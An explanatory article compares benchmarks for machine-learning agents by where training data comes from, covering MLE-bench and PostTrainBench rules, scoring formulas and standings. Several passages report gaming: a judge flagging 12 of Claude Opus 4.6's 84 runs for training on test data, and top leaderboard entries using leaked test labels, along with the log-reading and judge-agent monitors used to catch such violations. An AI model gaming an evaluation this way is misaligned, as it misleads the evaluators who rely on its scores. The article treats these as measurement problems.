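# Benchmarks for autonomous machine-learning agents: supplied datasets versus data the agent must find

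## What machine-learning agents are tested on and where the data comes from

A machine-learning agent is a language model that builds other machine-learning models. It receives a task, a computer and a time limit, then writes code to train a model, runs the code, reads the score and tries again. Researchers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. A major difference between benchmarks is where the training data comes from. Some supply a prepared dataset with every task, while others supply a goal and an internet connection, and the agent has to find or make the examples. A benchmark's data condition is its rules on which training data the agent receives and what else it may use.

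### How an agent builds a model

Each benchmark involves two models, the agent and the model it trains. The agent is a large general-purpose language model such as Claude or GPT. The trained model is usually far smaller and does one job. The benchmark scores the trained model, and readers infer the agent's ability from that score.

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold (or harness in some papers), turns that text into action. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the scaffold gives the model the history so far, picks out any command in the reply, runs it, appends the output to the history and repeats. A command may open a file, launch a training job or search the web.

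Rank and colleagues report a run in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to make Google's small model Gemma 3 4B better at writing Python functions. The run took 104 turns and a little over nine hours. The agent first tested Gemma, which solved none of 20 trial problems. Then it searched the web for a dataset, wrote a training script and launched it on about 203,000 examples. The job timed out after nearly six hours, 38% done. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again and fetched a missing file that had kept the test from running. With 48 minutes left, it fitted in another round of training on 30,000 examples. Most of this work was ordinary engineering, but the agent also had to choose a dataset, which many benchmarks don't require.

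### Training, validation and test sets

As a running example, suppose an agent must build a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. This one labels a patient's question "emergency", "see a doctor" or "treat at home". This requires three separate sets of questions with correct labels. The training set contains the examples used to adjust the model's internal numbers. The validation set is kept out of training and used to compare candidate models. The test set is used to compute the final score and should not inform any choices about the model.

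Validation and test sets are kept apart, even though neither is used for training, because picking the version with the best validation score favors versions that scored well by luck. Suppose an agent builds 50 versions of the classifier, each of which would get 80% of patients' questions right in the long run, and compares them on 200 validation questions. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. If the versions made their mistakes independently, the best of the 50 would score around 86%. Real versions share many mistakes, so the inflation is smaller, but the winner's validation score still overstates its accuracy. Scoring the winner on a fresh test set removes this bias.

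Kaggle is a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, with a public leaderboard during the contest and a private one for the final ranking. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *MLE-bench*, found that people's submissions sometimes overfit to the public leaderboard, so they compare agents' scores with the private one. Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RSIBench-Data*, require the agent to pick its final model from selection scores alone, before it sees any official result.

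### Base models and post-training

An agent could train the medical classifier from scratch, but several recent benchmarks give it a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text. A base model may have learned enough medicine to link chest pain with emergencies and still respond to a patient's question with three more patients' questions, because pages on health forums continue that way. Rank and colleagues say the base models in their tests often fail because they format the answer incorrectly, not because they lack the knowledge.

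Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into one that follows instructions or does a given task well. The most common form is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects pairs of an input x and a desired output y, here a patient's question and its label, and training adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimize the sum of −log p_θ(y | x) over all pairs. This raises the probability that the model assigns to the desired outputs. In reinforcement learning, the main alternative, the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. Both methods require a set of questions, and supervised fine-tuning also requires the answers.

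### One task under five data conditions

In a supplied-dataset benchmark, the agent is given the data for its task. The standard example is MLE-bench, in which Chan and colleagues provide a description, a dataset, a train-test split and grading code for each task. Suppose an agent receives 20,000 questions from patients, each labelled by a nurse, and a page describing them. Someone else has already judged the data relevant and decided that three labels are enough, what to do when two nurses disagreed, and which questions were too garbled to keep. The agent chooses the type of model and its settings, how many questions to hold back for validation, and which version to submit. It can still do some data work, such as dropping suspicious examples or correcting for the fact that emergencies are rare.

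If the agent keeps the 20,000 questions but can also add whatever it finds, it has to do data discovery, which means finding outside datasets that may help and judging whether they are usable. *DataMaster* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent system for this situation and lists the obstacles to turning a promising download into a usable training file: uncertain relevance, unclear licences, label mapping, format conversion, filtering and the removal of duplicates. In the medical task, a hospital's records may use five levels of urgency, and the agent has to decide where the middle one goes in a scheme of three. A set of exam questions for medical students is about medicine but may help little, because patients don't write like examiners. A dump of forum posts may contain some of the test questions, which would be a case of contamination, the presence of test questions or answers,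 or close copies of them, in the training data.

Du and colleagues write the goal as an optimisation problem:

D* = arg max E(T, a₀, D), over all D in Π_B(D₀)

D₀ is the data the agent starts with, Π_B(D₀) is the set of data configurations it can reach from there within a budget B, and E is the score on task T when a fixed learning algorithm a₀ trains on configuration D. In practice, nobody can list the candidate datasets in advance because they are scattered over the open web, and the agent often learns how useful a dataset is only after cleaning it and training on it. If every search fails, the agent still has the original 20,000 questions.

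In a supplied-pool benchmark, the agent receives far more examples than it may use and must choose among them, so it doesn't have to search for data. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has agents pick 10,000 examples from a collection of 665,000 that pair images with text. The medical equivalent might be choosing 10,000 labelled questions from 600,000 drawn from forums, helplines and textbooks. This work is called data curation, which means selecting, cleaning, converting and mixing examples into a training set. The agent must decide how many questions should come from helplines, and whether to favour questions that the current model gets wrong. Such a question may describe a rare kind of emergency that the model badly needs to train on, or it may have a wrong label that will do harm. The agent can't tell which from the size of the model's error.

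Kang and colleagues' benchmark scores a selection rule π as S(π) = E(T(M₀, π(D_pool))), where M₀ is the starting model, T is the training procedure, E is the evaluation, and π(D_pool) is the set of at most B examples that π selects from the data pool. The agent controls only π, so apart from random variation between training runs, a better score has to come from better data.

Without the pool, the agent has only twenty labelled questions. That is far too few to train on, but they show how patients write and roughly where the line runs between "see a doctor" and "treat at home". The agent has to produce the rest, for instance by having a language model write them. In a benchmark by Meng and colleagues with a similar setup, agents receive a task description, seed examples or seed code repositories, and diagnostics of the base model, but no ready-made training corpus. Meng and colleagues provide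 the seeds because, in their view, synthetic data otherwise tends to collapse into simple rule-based examples detached from real tasks. In the medical case, the agent might invent thousands of emergencies that nearly all mention chest pain, and the classifier would learn to look for those two words. The agent must also label every question it invents, which was previously the nurse's job, and any mistakes in its medical judgement end up in the training set.

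Open-data benchmarks are at the far end of the range. The agent receives a base model and an instruction to make it as good as possible at a task, such as sorting patients' questions by urgency. The main example, PostTrainBench (Rank and colleagues), supplies no starter code, training data or training settings. The agent may use a public dataset, convert one built for another purpose, write its own examples or mix all of these. In one run on a health benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 made up patients' questions such as "I've been having headaches for the past few days" and wrote suitable answers to train on. The agent must also choose the form of the examples, such as whether each has a bare label or a short explanation followed by a label. Time spent looking for data reduces the time left for training.

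In addition to a goal, the agent in PostTrainBench has a graphics processor and a script that scores its model on the target benchmark. The agent can learn a good deal about the test's format and difficulty from the script.

The agent does not gain freedom at every step across the five set-ups just described, because the people who design these tests can also fix the training or leave it to the agent. The table shows who makes each decision in each set-up. "Author" means whoever designed the test.

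| Decision | Fixed dataset | Dataset plus outside data | Large pool | Seed examples | Goal and web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where examples come from | Author | Author, then agent | Author | Agent, within permitted sources | Agent |
| Which examples to train on | Agent, from a ready set | Agent | Agent, up to a limit | Agent | Agent |
| Where the answers come from | Author | Author for the supplied part | Author | Agent | Agent, or the makers of data it finds |
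| Which model to train | Agent | Author | Author | Author | Author |
| How to train it | Agent | Author | Author | Author, apart from a few settings | Agent |

An agent that moves from a fixed dataset to a large pool can select its data but no longer controls the model or its training. If its ranking against other agents also changes, the new data source is only one possible cause.

### Why laboratories and evaluators use the scores

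AI companies and outside evaluators want to know how much AI research AI can do by itself, since systems that speed up their own development could advance faster than people can check them. Chan and colleagues introduced MLE-bench for this purpose in 2024 and suggested using it in the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, which reports the model's safety tests, lists two relevant benchmarks under "AI self-improvement". MLE-Bench Revised supplies competition data, while PostTrainBench Lite requires the agent to decide how to construct its training data. The same section reports that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and development.

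Anthropic gave a separate conclusion on automated AI research and development when it released Claude Fable 5.1 in 2026, and presented it alongside METR's external testing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, charts the public PostTrainBench scores and describes them as reflecting "broad post-training competence".

How well any of these scores reflects the ability to do research depends partly on how often research begins with a finished dataset. Chan and colleagues concede that the tasks in MLE-bench have clean, well-documented datasets, while in real AI research working out the dataset and the metrics is part of the problem. Du and colleagues call data engineering "largely manual and ad hoc", but they have a reason to stress the point because they are introducing a system meant to automate it. Chan and colleagues' concession deserves more weight because it goes against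 their own interest.

Until recently, benchmarks rarely tested whether agents could find their own data. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025) compared 19 evaluations of data-science agents with a list of 16 data-science activities. Nearly all of the evaluations involved modelling. None called for data acquisition, which the survey defines as obtaining or generating relevant data. Only one required agents to discover new data sources, and it did not score them on doing so. The gap has since narrowed with PostTrainBench and the other 2026 benchmarks described here, but most of the older evidence about these agents' abilities comes from tasks where the data had already been prepared.

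Does a high score with a supplied dataset predict a high score without one, and vice versa? The two scores may be correlated, because an agent that can't debug a training script or manage its time will do badly in both cases. But they may also diverge, because an agent could be excellent at training an accurate model on the nurses' 20,000 questions and very bad at finding or writing 20,000 of its own.

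## What the main benchmarks supply, fix and forbid

### How Kaggle competitions became MLE-bench

To build MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues started with 5,673 finished Kaggle competitions. They dropped the community competitions, which are vetted less for quality, and reviewed the remaining 586 by hand. They kept 75 for the benchmark and seven more for developing agents. The tasks range from classifying cats and dogs to finding ink in scans of ancient scrolls. The researchers estimate that an experienced engineer could write a sensible solution to 22 of the tasks in under two hours, excluding model training time. Another 38 would take two to ten hours, and the last 15 would take longer.

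The selection criteria determine much of what the benchmark can test. A competition's description had to be clear enough that nobody would need the discussion forum or outside material to understand the task. The competition could not require downloading data from any website other than Kaggle. Its training and test examples had to come from the same distribution, meaning roughly that both sets contain the same kinds of cases in the same proportions.

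The distribution rule let Chan and colleagues make new test sets from old training data. But it also excludes a common problem in applied machine learning, where the training data differ from the data the model will be used on. Suppose a children's clinic wants the medical classifier from the previous section, but all 20,000 questions the nurses labelled came from adult patients. A good engineer would notice the mismatch and look for questions from parents. No task like this could pass the screening, so a high score on MLE-bench is no evidence that an agent would notice the mismatch.

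Agents still have plenty of work to do with the data. One contest has about seven million training examples of products to classify, while another has 144 scanned pages to clean up. An agent that loads the first dataset carelessly will run out of memory, and one that trains a large model on the second will probably overfit.

### New test sets from old training data

Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues held back part of the public training data as a new test set, usually a tenth of it. They made exceptions where a tenth would have been unreasonable. For a contest on New York taxi fares, a tenth was more than five million rides, so they held back 9,914, the size of the original test set.

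They also had to keep related examples from appearing in both the training and test sets. In a contest on lung disease, they moved whole patients to the test set, because a model could otherwise do well by recognising people from its training data. In a contest on what customers of the clothing chain H&M would buy next, they held back the last seven days of purchases.

Because of these new splits, agents train on somewhat less data than the human competitors had. This hardly matters with a million examples, but it may matter in a contest on kidney images, where the agent gets five training images and the original entrants had eight. In the scroll contest, one of the three training samples became the entire test set, so the result depends heavily on which sample was chosen.

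To compare the old and new test sets, Chan and colleagues scored Kaggle's example submission on both and checked that the results were similar. This is a weak check if the example submission is a dummy. In a contest on interactions between atoms, whose description they reprint, every prediction in the example is zero, so its score depends only on the correct answers and not on how hard they are to predict. They also confirmed that gold-medal submissions gave results consistent with the human leaderboard, which is better evidence. They expect scores to be comparable "especially on average", which seems fair, though this is less certain for a medal in any one contest.

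### What a medal measures

MLE-bench places each submission on the competition's private leaderboard, as if the agent had entered at the time, and awards medals by Kaggle's rules. In a contest with 2,000 teams, the top 200 earn at least a bronze, the top 100 at least a silver and the top 14 a gold. With 80 teams, the top 32 earn at least a bronze. The headline score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal, so a gold counts the same as a bronze.

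This makes the score all-or-nothing on every task, so an agent that climbs from last place to just below bronze gains nothing. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model in the original tests, beat the median human entry in 29.4% of attempts but won a medal in only 16.9%. A bronze medal is also much easier to win in some contests than in others. In three of the 22 easiest contests, the top human score is so close to the median that a tiny improvement can carry an agent past hundreds of teams.

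Medals are also an odd way to compare agents with people. Human entrants often had weeks or months, while an agent normally gets 24 hours. But the agent can use methods that nobody had invented when some of these contests ran. Only nine people have won medals in more than 75 Kaggle competitions, so a perfect score on MLE-bench would match a record that the best human competitors built over years.

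### MLE-bench's rules on the internet and outside data

An agent on MLE-bench submits a file of predictions but need not submit the model that made them. A large language model could therefore read the patients' questions in the medical task and label them itself, without training a model. To prevent this, Chan and colleagues require the predictions to come from a separate model and forbid the agent to label the test data by hand. They also forbid it to look at other people's solutions, many of which are on Kaggle and GitHub.

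They provide two tools for catching violations. In the first, a language model reads the logs to check whether the agent wrote its predictions by hand, called another company's language model for help, or obtained data or code "through unauthorized means". The second compares the agent's code with the contest's 50 top public notebooks. Similarity above 60% leads to disqualification and further review.

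MLE-bench is a supplied-dataset benchmark in the sense that every task comes with enough data to solve it, but it has no explicit ban on outside data and no ban on internet access. Chan and colleagues only ask developers to report whether their agent had internet access, along with the hardware, the running time and any solutions included in the prompt. Two scores on the same leaderboard can therefore come from an agent that had only the supplied files and one that was free to search for more.

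In the atoms contest, it is unclear whether the agent may use outside data. The contest description includes Kaggle's deadline for disclosing "any external data or pre-trained models" on the official forum. So people could use outside data, and some of the human scores that set the medal thresholds may have depended on it. The agent reads the same sentence years after the deadline. MLE-bench's instructions override the competition's wherever the two conflict, but they don't cover this point.

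Internet access here also risks exposing the test labels. Many of the new test sets came from Kaggle's public training data, so anyone with a Kaggle account may be able to download the correct answers. An agent looking for more examples of the same kind could find the test set with its labels.

Agents get less feedback during a run than human Kaggle entrants did. Kaggle often allows entrants up to five submissions a day and shows them a public score for each. MLE-bench provides a tool that checks whether a submission file has the right format but doesn't score it. To compare two models, the agent has to set aside some of its training data as a validation set, one of the main skills in ordinary machine learning.

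### PostTrainBench's tasks and rules

Rank and colleagues created the 28 tasks in PostTrainBench by pairing each of four small base models with each of seven existing tests. The models are Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B and Google's Gemma-3-4B, where the last number in each name is the size in billions of parameters. The tests cover mathematics, science, programming, health advice, creative writing and function calling, in which a model has to turn a request into a correctly formatted command for another program.

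For each task, the agent has ten hours on one Nvidia H100, a powerful data-centre chip. It has unrestricted internet access, and its instructions allow "complete freedom in your approach: data sources, training methods, etc."

The main limit on that freedom is that the agent may not train on the test's questions or answers, even if it writes new answers to the questions or new questions for the answers. It also may not alter the scoring script or the chat templates, which are the fixed text placed around each message to the model. It may train only the base model it received and may not submit the official assistant version of that model.

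The rules also restrict synthetic data. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini grades the writing and health tests, so agents need a key to OpenAI's paid service to score their models. Rank and colleagues forbid using the key for anything else, because an agent could otherwise have a much stronger model write its whole training set. The agent can still write examples itself, as Claude Opus 4.5 did with the patients' headaches. It may also download an open model and have it write examples on the agent's own machine, because the rules forbid only training that model, submitting it or inspecting its internals. This would leave fewer hours for training.

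To enforce the rules, a second AI agent reads the code from each run and decides whether the first agent trained on test data or used a forbidden model. If it can't tell whether the training data overlaps with the test data, it is supposed to count that as a violation. The run then gets the base model's score, as though the first agent had done nothing.

PostTrainBench does let agents look at the test questions, though, and run the test as often as time permits, which is far more help than they get on MLE-bench. In the run described in the previous section, Opus 4.5 checked its models on 150 of HumanEval's 164 programming problems. An agent can see which kinds of question its model fails, look for training data of that kind, and test again. It can also keep whichever version happened to score best, and PostTrainBench has no fresh test set to remove that luck. For a model that solves 37% of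 150 problems, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about four percentage points.

### How PostTrainBench computes its score

The seven tests differ greatly in difficulty, and a plain average would mostly reflect the ones where large gains are possible. Rank and colleagues instead weight each test by how much its score rises from the base models to the official assistants, the versions that the models' own makers post-trained. They first average each test over the four models. The weight of test i is then

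wᵢ = 1 / (official scoreᵢ − base scoreᵢ)

divided by the sum of all seven such values, so that the weights add up to one.

On AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, the base models average 1.7% and the official assistants 29.2%. The gap is 27.5 points, and its inverse is 0.0364. On BFCL, the function-calling test, the averages are 1.5% and 85.0%, so the gap is 83.5 points and its inverse is 0.0120. The inverses of all seven gaps sum to 0.1606, so AIME gets 22.6% of the weight and BFCL gets 7.5%. With all seven weights applied, the official assistants score 51.1, which is the benchmark's reference score, and the untrained base models score 7.5.

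The table shows the calculation for Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent that Rank and colleagues tested. The last column is the weight times the improvement over the base models.

| Test | Skill | Base models (%) | Official assistants (%) | Weight (%) | Trained by Opus 4.6 (%) | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 29.2 | 22.6 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 36.2 | 22.5 | 25.5 | 3.8 |
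| HealthBench-Easy | Health advice | 9.5 | 43.3 | 18.4 | 18.8 | 1.7 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 12.8 | 71.5 | 10.6 | 24.7 | 1.3 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 20.4 | 87.0 | 9.4 | 41.0 | 1.9 |
| ArenaHard-Writing | Creative writing | 1.3 | 70.2 | 9.0 | 7.8 | 0.6 |
| BFCL | Function calling | 1.5 | 85.0 | 7.5 | 75.9 | 5.5 |

Rank and colleagues describe the formula as weighting harder benchmarks more heavily. That is true of each percentage point, since a point on AIME is worth three times as much as a point on function calling. But there are more points to win on function calling, and the two effects cancel exactly. Closing the whole gap adds 0.226 × 27.5 = 6.2 points on AIME and 0.075 × 83.5 = 6.2 points on function calling. The formula therefore amounts to

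score = 7.5 + 43.6 × (average share of the gap closed)

Opus 4.6 closed about 36% of the gap on average, which gives its score of 23.2, allowing for rounding. More than a third of its gain came from function calling, the test with the smallest weight, because it came closest to the official assistants on that test.

The second-largest gain, on GPQA, is less impressive than it looks. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%, but the base models score only 8.5% because of the formatting errors mentioned earlier. A model that had learned only to give a random option in the correct format would gain 3.7 points overall, and the models that Opus 4.6 trained gained 3.8.

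AIME has a different weakness, its small size. The 2025 competition has 30 problems, so the four models make 120 attempts between them. The rise from 1.7% to 5.0% means about six correct answers instead of two. Each extra correct answer adds almost 0.2 points to the overall score.

Much of what the agents achieved outside function calling seems achievable with a good prompt and no training. Rank and colleagues also ran the untrained base models with a few worked examples in the prompt and without the chat template. Those models scored 18.1, well above the 7.5 they get under the benchmark's fixed prompts. Opus 4.6's lead over 18.1 comes entirely from function calling. On the other six tests together, the models it trained earn 17.5 points, and the untrained models with better prompts earn 18.0. The comparison understates Opus 4.6's results a little, because the judge flagged 12 of its 84 runs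 for contamination and the rules replace such results with the base model's score.

The official assistants are a reference point, not an upper limit. Their makers used far more computing power but had to produce models that could do many things, while an agent on PostTrainBench builds a separate model for each test and can ignore everything else. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own assistant version. An agent could in principle beat the official assistants' overall score of 51.1 without building a good general assistant.

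### Time and computing budgets

One pass through MLE-bench takes up to 1,800 hours of GPU time, and one pass through PostTrainBench takes up to 280. Rank and colleagues put the GPU cost of PostTrainBench at up to about $840, plus from under $35 to about $910 for the agent. Because of costs like these, both groups ran most of their main experiments only three times, and some only once.

The hardware and time budget did little to limit the agents in the first MLE-bench tests. GPT-4o won medals in 9.1% of attempts with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, and Chan and colleagues found no sign in the logs they read that it had tried to use the second GPU. Giving it more than four times as many hours raised its score from 8.7% to 11.8%. Repeated attempts helped more. o1-preview's score doubled to 34.1% when a medal in any of eight attempts counted, although an agent working alone would have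 to choose which attempt to submit without being told which had earned a medal.

On PostTrainBench, agents reach 10 to 12% after one hour. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving until the ten-hour limit. Rank and colleagues also tried 20-hour runs but abandoned them because agents often stopped well before the tenth hour.

### The two protocols compared

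| | MLE-bench | PostTrainBench |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplied | A training set for each contest, plus test inputs without answers | No training data |
| What the agent may change | The model, the training method, the validation set and how to use the data | The training data, the training method and its settings |
| What is fixed | The task, the metric and the test set | The base model, the target test, the prompts and the chat templates |
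| Outside data | No explicit rule | Allowed, except test questions and answers |
| Internet access | Optional, with a request to report it | Unrestricted |
| Other main prohibitions | Labelling test data by hand, viewing others' solutions | Training or submitting another model, changing the scoring script, using the OpenAI key to make data |
| Feedback during the run | A format check | Scores on the target test |
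| Budget per task | 24 hours, one A10 GPU by default | 10 hours, one H100 GPU |
| Reference score | A bronze medal on the human leaderboard | 51.1, from the official assistants |

MLE-bench and PostTrainBench differ in much more than their data. An agent that does well on MLE-bench and badly on PostTrainBench may be poor at finding data, but it may also be poor at training language models, which is only a small part of MLE-bench. The agent also has less than half as much time on PostTrainBench.

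AIRS-Bench specifies a problem, a dataset and a metric for every task, which makes it similar to MLE-bench. FT-Bench supplies optional data with some of its tasks. An average over all its tasks would mix two data conditions, so results with and without the optional data are more informative when reported separately. Kang and colleagues supply a data pool, Meng and colleagues supply seed examples, and both largely fix the training procedure.

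### Current standings

MLE-bench scores have risen quickly. In October 2024 the best agent scored about 17%, using o1-preview with AIDE, a scaffold designed for Kaggle contests. The highest score on the public leaderboard is now 77.8%, from a February 2026 entry called Disarray that combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Its developers acknowledge that it uses test labels leaked by some of the tasks. The same is true of the runner-up, LoongFlow, at 62.7%.

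The best entries without such an admission are MLEvolve and PiEvolve, which both score 61.3% and rely mainly on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. MLEvolve needed only 12 hours per task. The leaderboard has marked leakage only since April 2025, and only when developers report it, so an unmarked score may still involve leakage. The maintainers plan to repair the faulty tasks and then replace the leaderboard.

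Better models explain only part of the rise. Famou-Agent, a system that runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 43.6% in October 2025. Version 2.0 scored 59.6% that December with the same model and the same 24-hour running time. The 16-point gain must come mostly from the scaffold.

Scaffolds matter on PostTrainBench too. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% with OpenAI's scaffold and 7.7% with the open-source OpenCode, barely above the untrained models. In Rank and colleagues' 2026 results, Opus 4.6 leads with 23.2%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 21.6% and GPT-5.2 with 21.4%. Standard deviations across three runs are 1.1 to 2.4 points, so the order of the top three could easily change with more runs. The improvement over time is clearer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, less than half of what Opus 4.6 reached within roughly six months. These results don't include GPT-5.6 or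 Claude Fable 5.1, so 23.2% is probably well below what the best agents can do now.

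## What each design can measure in principle

Du and colleagues write the score of a model that an agent has built as E(T, a, D), where T is the task, a is the learning algorithm and D is the data. Here, a covers the type of model, the training method and its settings, and D covers the examples, their labels and the proportions of the mix.

In this notation, each kind of benchmark sends the agent looking for something different:

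| Benchmark | What stays fixed | What the agent looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied dataset | The source data D₀ | An a that makes E(T, a, D₀) high |
| Data curation | The algorithm a₀ | A D that makes E(T, a₀, D) high |
| Open data | The total budget B | An a and a D that together make E(T, a, D) high, with cost(a) + cost(D) ≤ B |

Real benchmarks are not quite this simple. An agent on MLE-bench can clean the supplied files or drop some of the examples, which gives it some control over D, but without internet access it can't outperform other agents by finding a better source. Meng and colleagues mainly test data work, but they also let agents choose some training settings from an approved list, so their comparison, as they acknowledge, is not based on data alone.

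No agent finds the best possible a or D. An agent's score reflects the best combination of a and D it found before the budget ran out. On an open-data benchmark, the score therefore also depends on how the agent split its time between looking for data and training.

### Why a final score can't show what caused a gain

Suppose an agent on an open-data benchmark raises the accuracy of its medical classifier from 60% to 75%. It replaced forum posts with questions from a helpline and increased training from one hour to five. It never tried the helpline questions with one hour of training, or the forum posts with five.

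The same final score of 75% could come from the new data, the longer training, or the two together. The data accounts for the whole improvement if one hour of training on the helpline questions would have reached 75%, and the longer training does if five hours on the forum posts would have. Or perhaps neither change would have helped by itself, because the helpline collection may be so large that one hour of training covers only a fraction of it, while in five hours on the forum posts the model would just learn their mistakes more thoroughly.

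*TrainExplorer* (2026) describes an agent that ran into this problem on PostTrainBench. In a single experiment, it added worked reasoning to its training examples and turned on packing, which fits several short examples into one training sequence. It couldn't tell which change had made the difference. *TrainExplorer* proposes a system of several agents that changes one component per experiment and compares the result with the previous version. On the smallest base model, the system scored 37.8 with this rule and 34.2 without it. The gap is modest and comes from only one base model, but it suggests that knowing the cause of a gain helps an agent find the next one. The rule can also miss changes that only work together, because a search that discards every change that doesn't help immediately will discard both.

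People reading a leaderboard have less information than the agent, because they usually see only the final score. *TrainExplorer* reports that AutoTrainess, which gives an agent structured tools for training, raised GPT-5.4's score on PostTrainBench from 19.0 to 26.9. Another system, ANDES, gives the agent a tool for generating training data and scored 33.4 with GLM-4.7. Rank and colleagues had measured the same model at 7.5 with a general-purpose scaffold, no better than doing nothing. Both improvements appear as higher scores in the same column, even though AutoTrainess was built around training and ANDES around data.

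### Two agents under different assumptions

Suppose agent A has a skill of 0.9 at training models and 0.4 at finding and preparing data, while agent B has 0.7 and 0.8. When a benchmark supplies the dataset, someone else has done most of the data work, so we can treat the data as a perfect 1 for both agents.

If the two skills multiply, A wins with supplied data, by 0.9 to 0.7. Without supplied data, A scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and B scores 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so B wins. Multiplication makes sense if bad work at either stage ruins the result, as when a flawless training script is run on 20,000 wrongly labelled questions.

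But the skills may be able to substitute for each other. An agent with mediocre data could use a training method that tolerates wrong labels, and an agent with excellent data might do fine with default settings. A simple way to represent this is to average the two skills. With equal weights, A wins by 0.95 to 0.85 with supplied data, and B wins by 0.75 to 0.65 without it. The ranking still flips, though the gap is smaller. If modelling has more than two thirds of the weight, A wins both with and without supplied data.

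Searching also takes time away from training. Suppose the skills multiply again, the budget is ten hours, and the score is also multiplied by the fraction of the budget left after searching. A spends two hours finding a dataset and scores 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.288. B searches carefully for five hours and scores 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.28, so its better data no longer makes up for the lost training time. If the budget doubles and the searches take as long as before, B wins again, by 0.42 to 0.32.

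The table also shows what happens when A's modelling skill rises from 0.9 to 1.

| Assumption | Supplied data: A, B | Open data: A, B | A's gain with supplied data | A's gain with open data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills multiply | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.36, 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Equal average | 0.95, 0.85 | 0.65, 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average, modelling counts 75% | 0.93, 0.78 | 0.78, 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
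| Skills multiply, search uses part of 10 hours | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.29, 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Skills multiply, search uses part of 20 hours | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.32, 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

A linear penalty for lost time is probably too harsh. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving on PostTrainBench after about five hours, so an agent like that could spend several more hours searching with little loss in performance. But searching took up about 44% of the total working time in Du and colleagues' runs. An average search step took 21 minutes, compared with 51 for a step of building and testing a training set, but there were nearly twice as many search steps.

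### When gains transfer

If the score averages the two skills, a gain in modelling adds the same number of points to A's score with and without supplied data, however bad A is at finding data. If the score multiplies them, A's score still rises by 11% on both benchmarks, but weak data skill keeps the score low when A must find its own data, so most of the gain in points is lost. An agent that finds no usable data gains nothing.

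Searching for data and training models compete for time on an open-data benchmark, so how an agent improved affects how much the improvement helps there. An agent that learned to train a good model in half the time can spend the other half looking for data, so the improvement may help even more than it does with a supplied dataset. But if the improvement came from training fifty models and combining them, the agent may have no time to do that once it also has to search.

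Better data skill, by contrast, should raise the score with supplied data very little. If A's data skill doubles to 0.8, its open-data score under multiplication doubles to 0.72, while its score with supplied data stays at 0.9. Some of the improvement could carry over, but only through the cleaning and selection that a supplied dataset still requires.

The skills surely aren't independent, though the analysis so far treats them as if they were. Better debugging helps an agent fix both a training script and a script that converts a downloaded file. If the score without supplied data is the product of the two skills, a new model that is 10% better at both will score 10% higher with supplied data and 21% higher without it. So even if the skills multiply, progress on MLE-bench could come with faster progress on PostTrainBench, provided the MLE-bench progress comes from general ability and not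 from tricks for Kaggle contests.

Test theorists have studied the same two ways that skills can combine in people. *Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT* (2025) defines a compensatory model as one that adds the skills, so a high level of either makes success likely. A non-compensatory model multiplies the chances of success on each skill, so a person needs both.

There is some evidence that language models' skills can combine by multiplying rather than adding. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 1,040 planning problems to 11 language models with up to 27 billion parameters and compared formulas for predicting which problems each model would solve. A formula that multiplied two skills gave the best balance of accuracy and simplicity, while one that added two skills predicted the answers hardly better than one that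 assumed a single skill. Larger models and longer reasoning improved one skill, working out what a single action would do, but barely changed the other. If modelling and data skill behaved like this, a better language model could be much stronger at one and still be held back by the other. But planning puzzles are very different from ten hours of machine-learning work, so this shows only that multiplication is a realistic possibility.

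*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect that skills rise together. It ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that, for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, tests of the same ability often agreed no more than tests of different abilities. A model that did well on one kind of test tended to do well on the others. However, the models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and nearly any test would rank the largest above the smallest. The best current agents are much closer together, so differences between particular skills could easily decide their order. The tests also used single questions, not long projects.

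### What each design leaves out or lets in

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the ability it is taken to measure. Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), argued that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test. In an earlier report, *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, he called it "a matter of degree, not all or none". A medal on MLE-bench may be good evidence that an agent can build a model from a prepared dataset but poor evidence that it can do machine-learning research.

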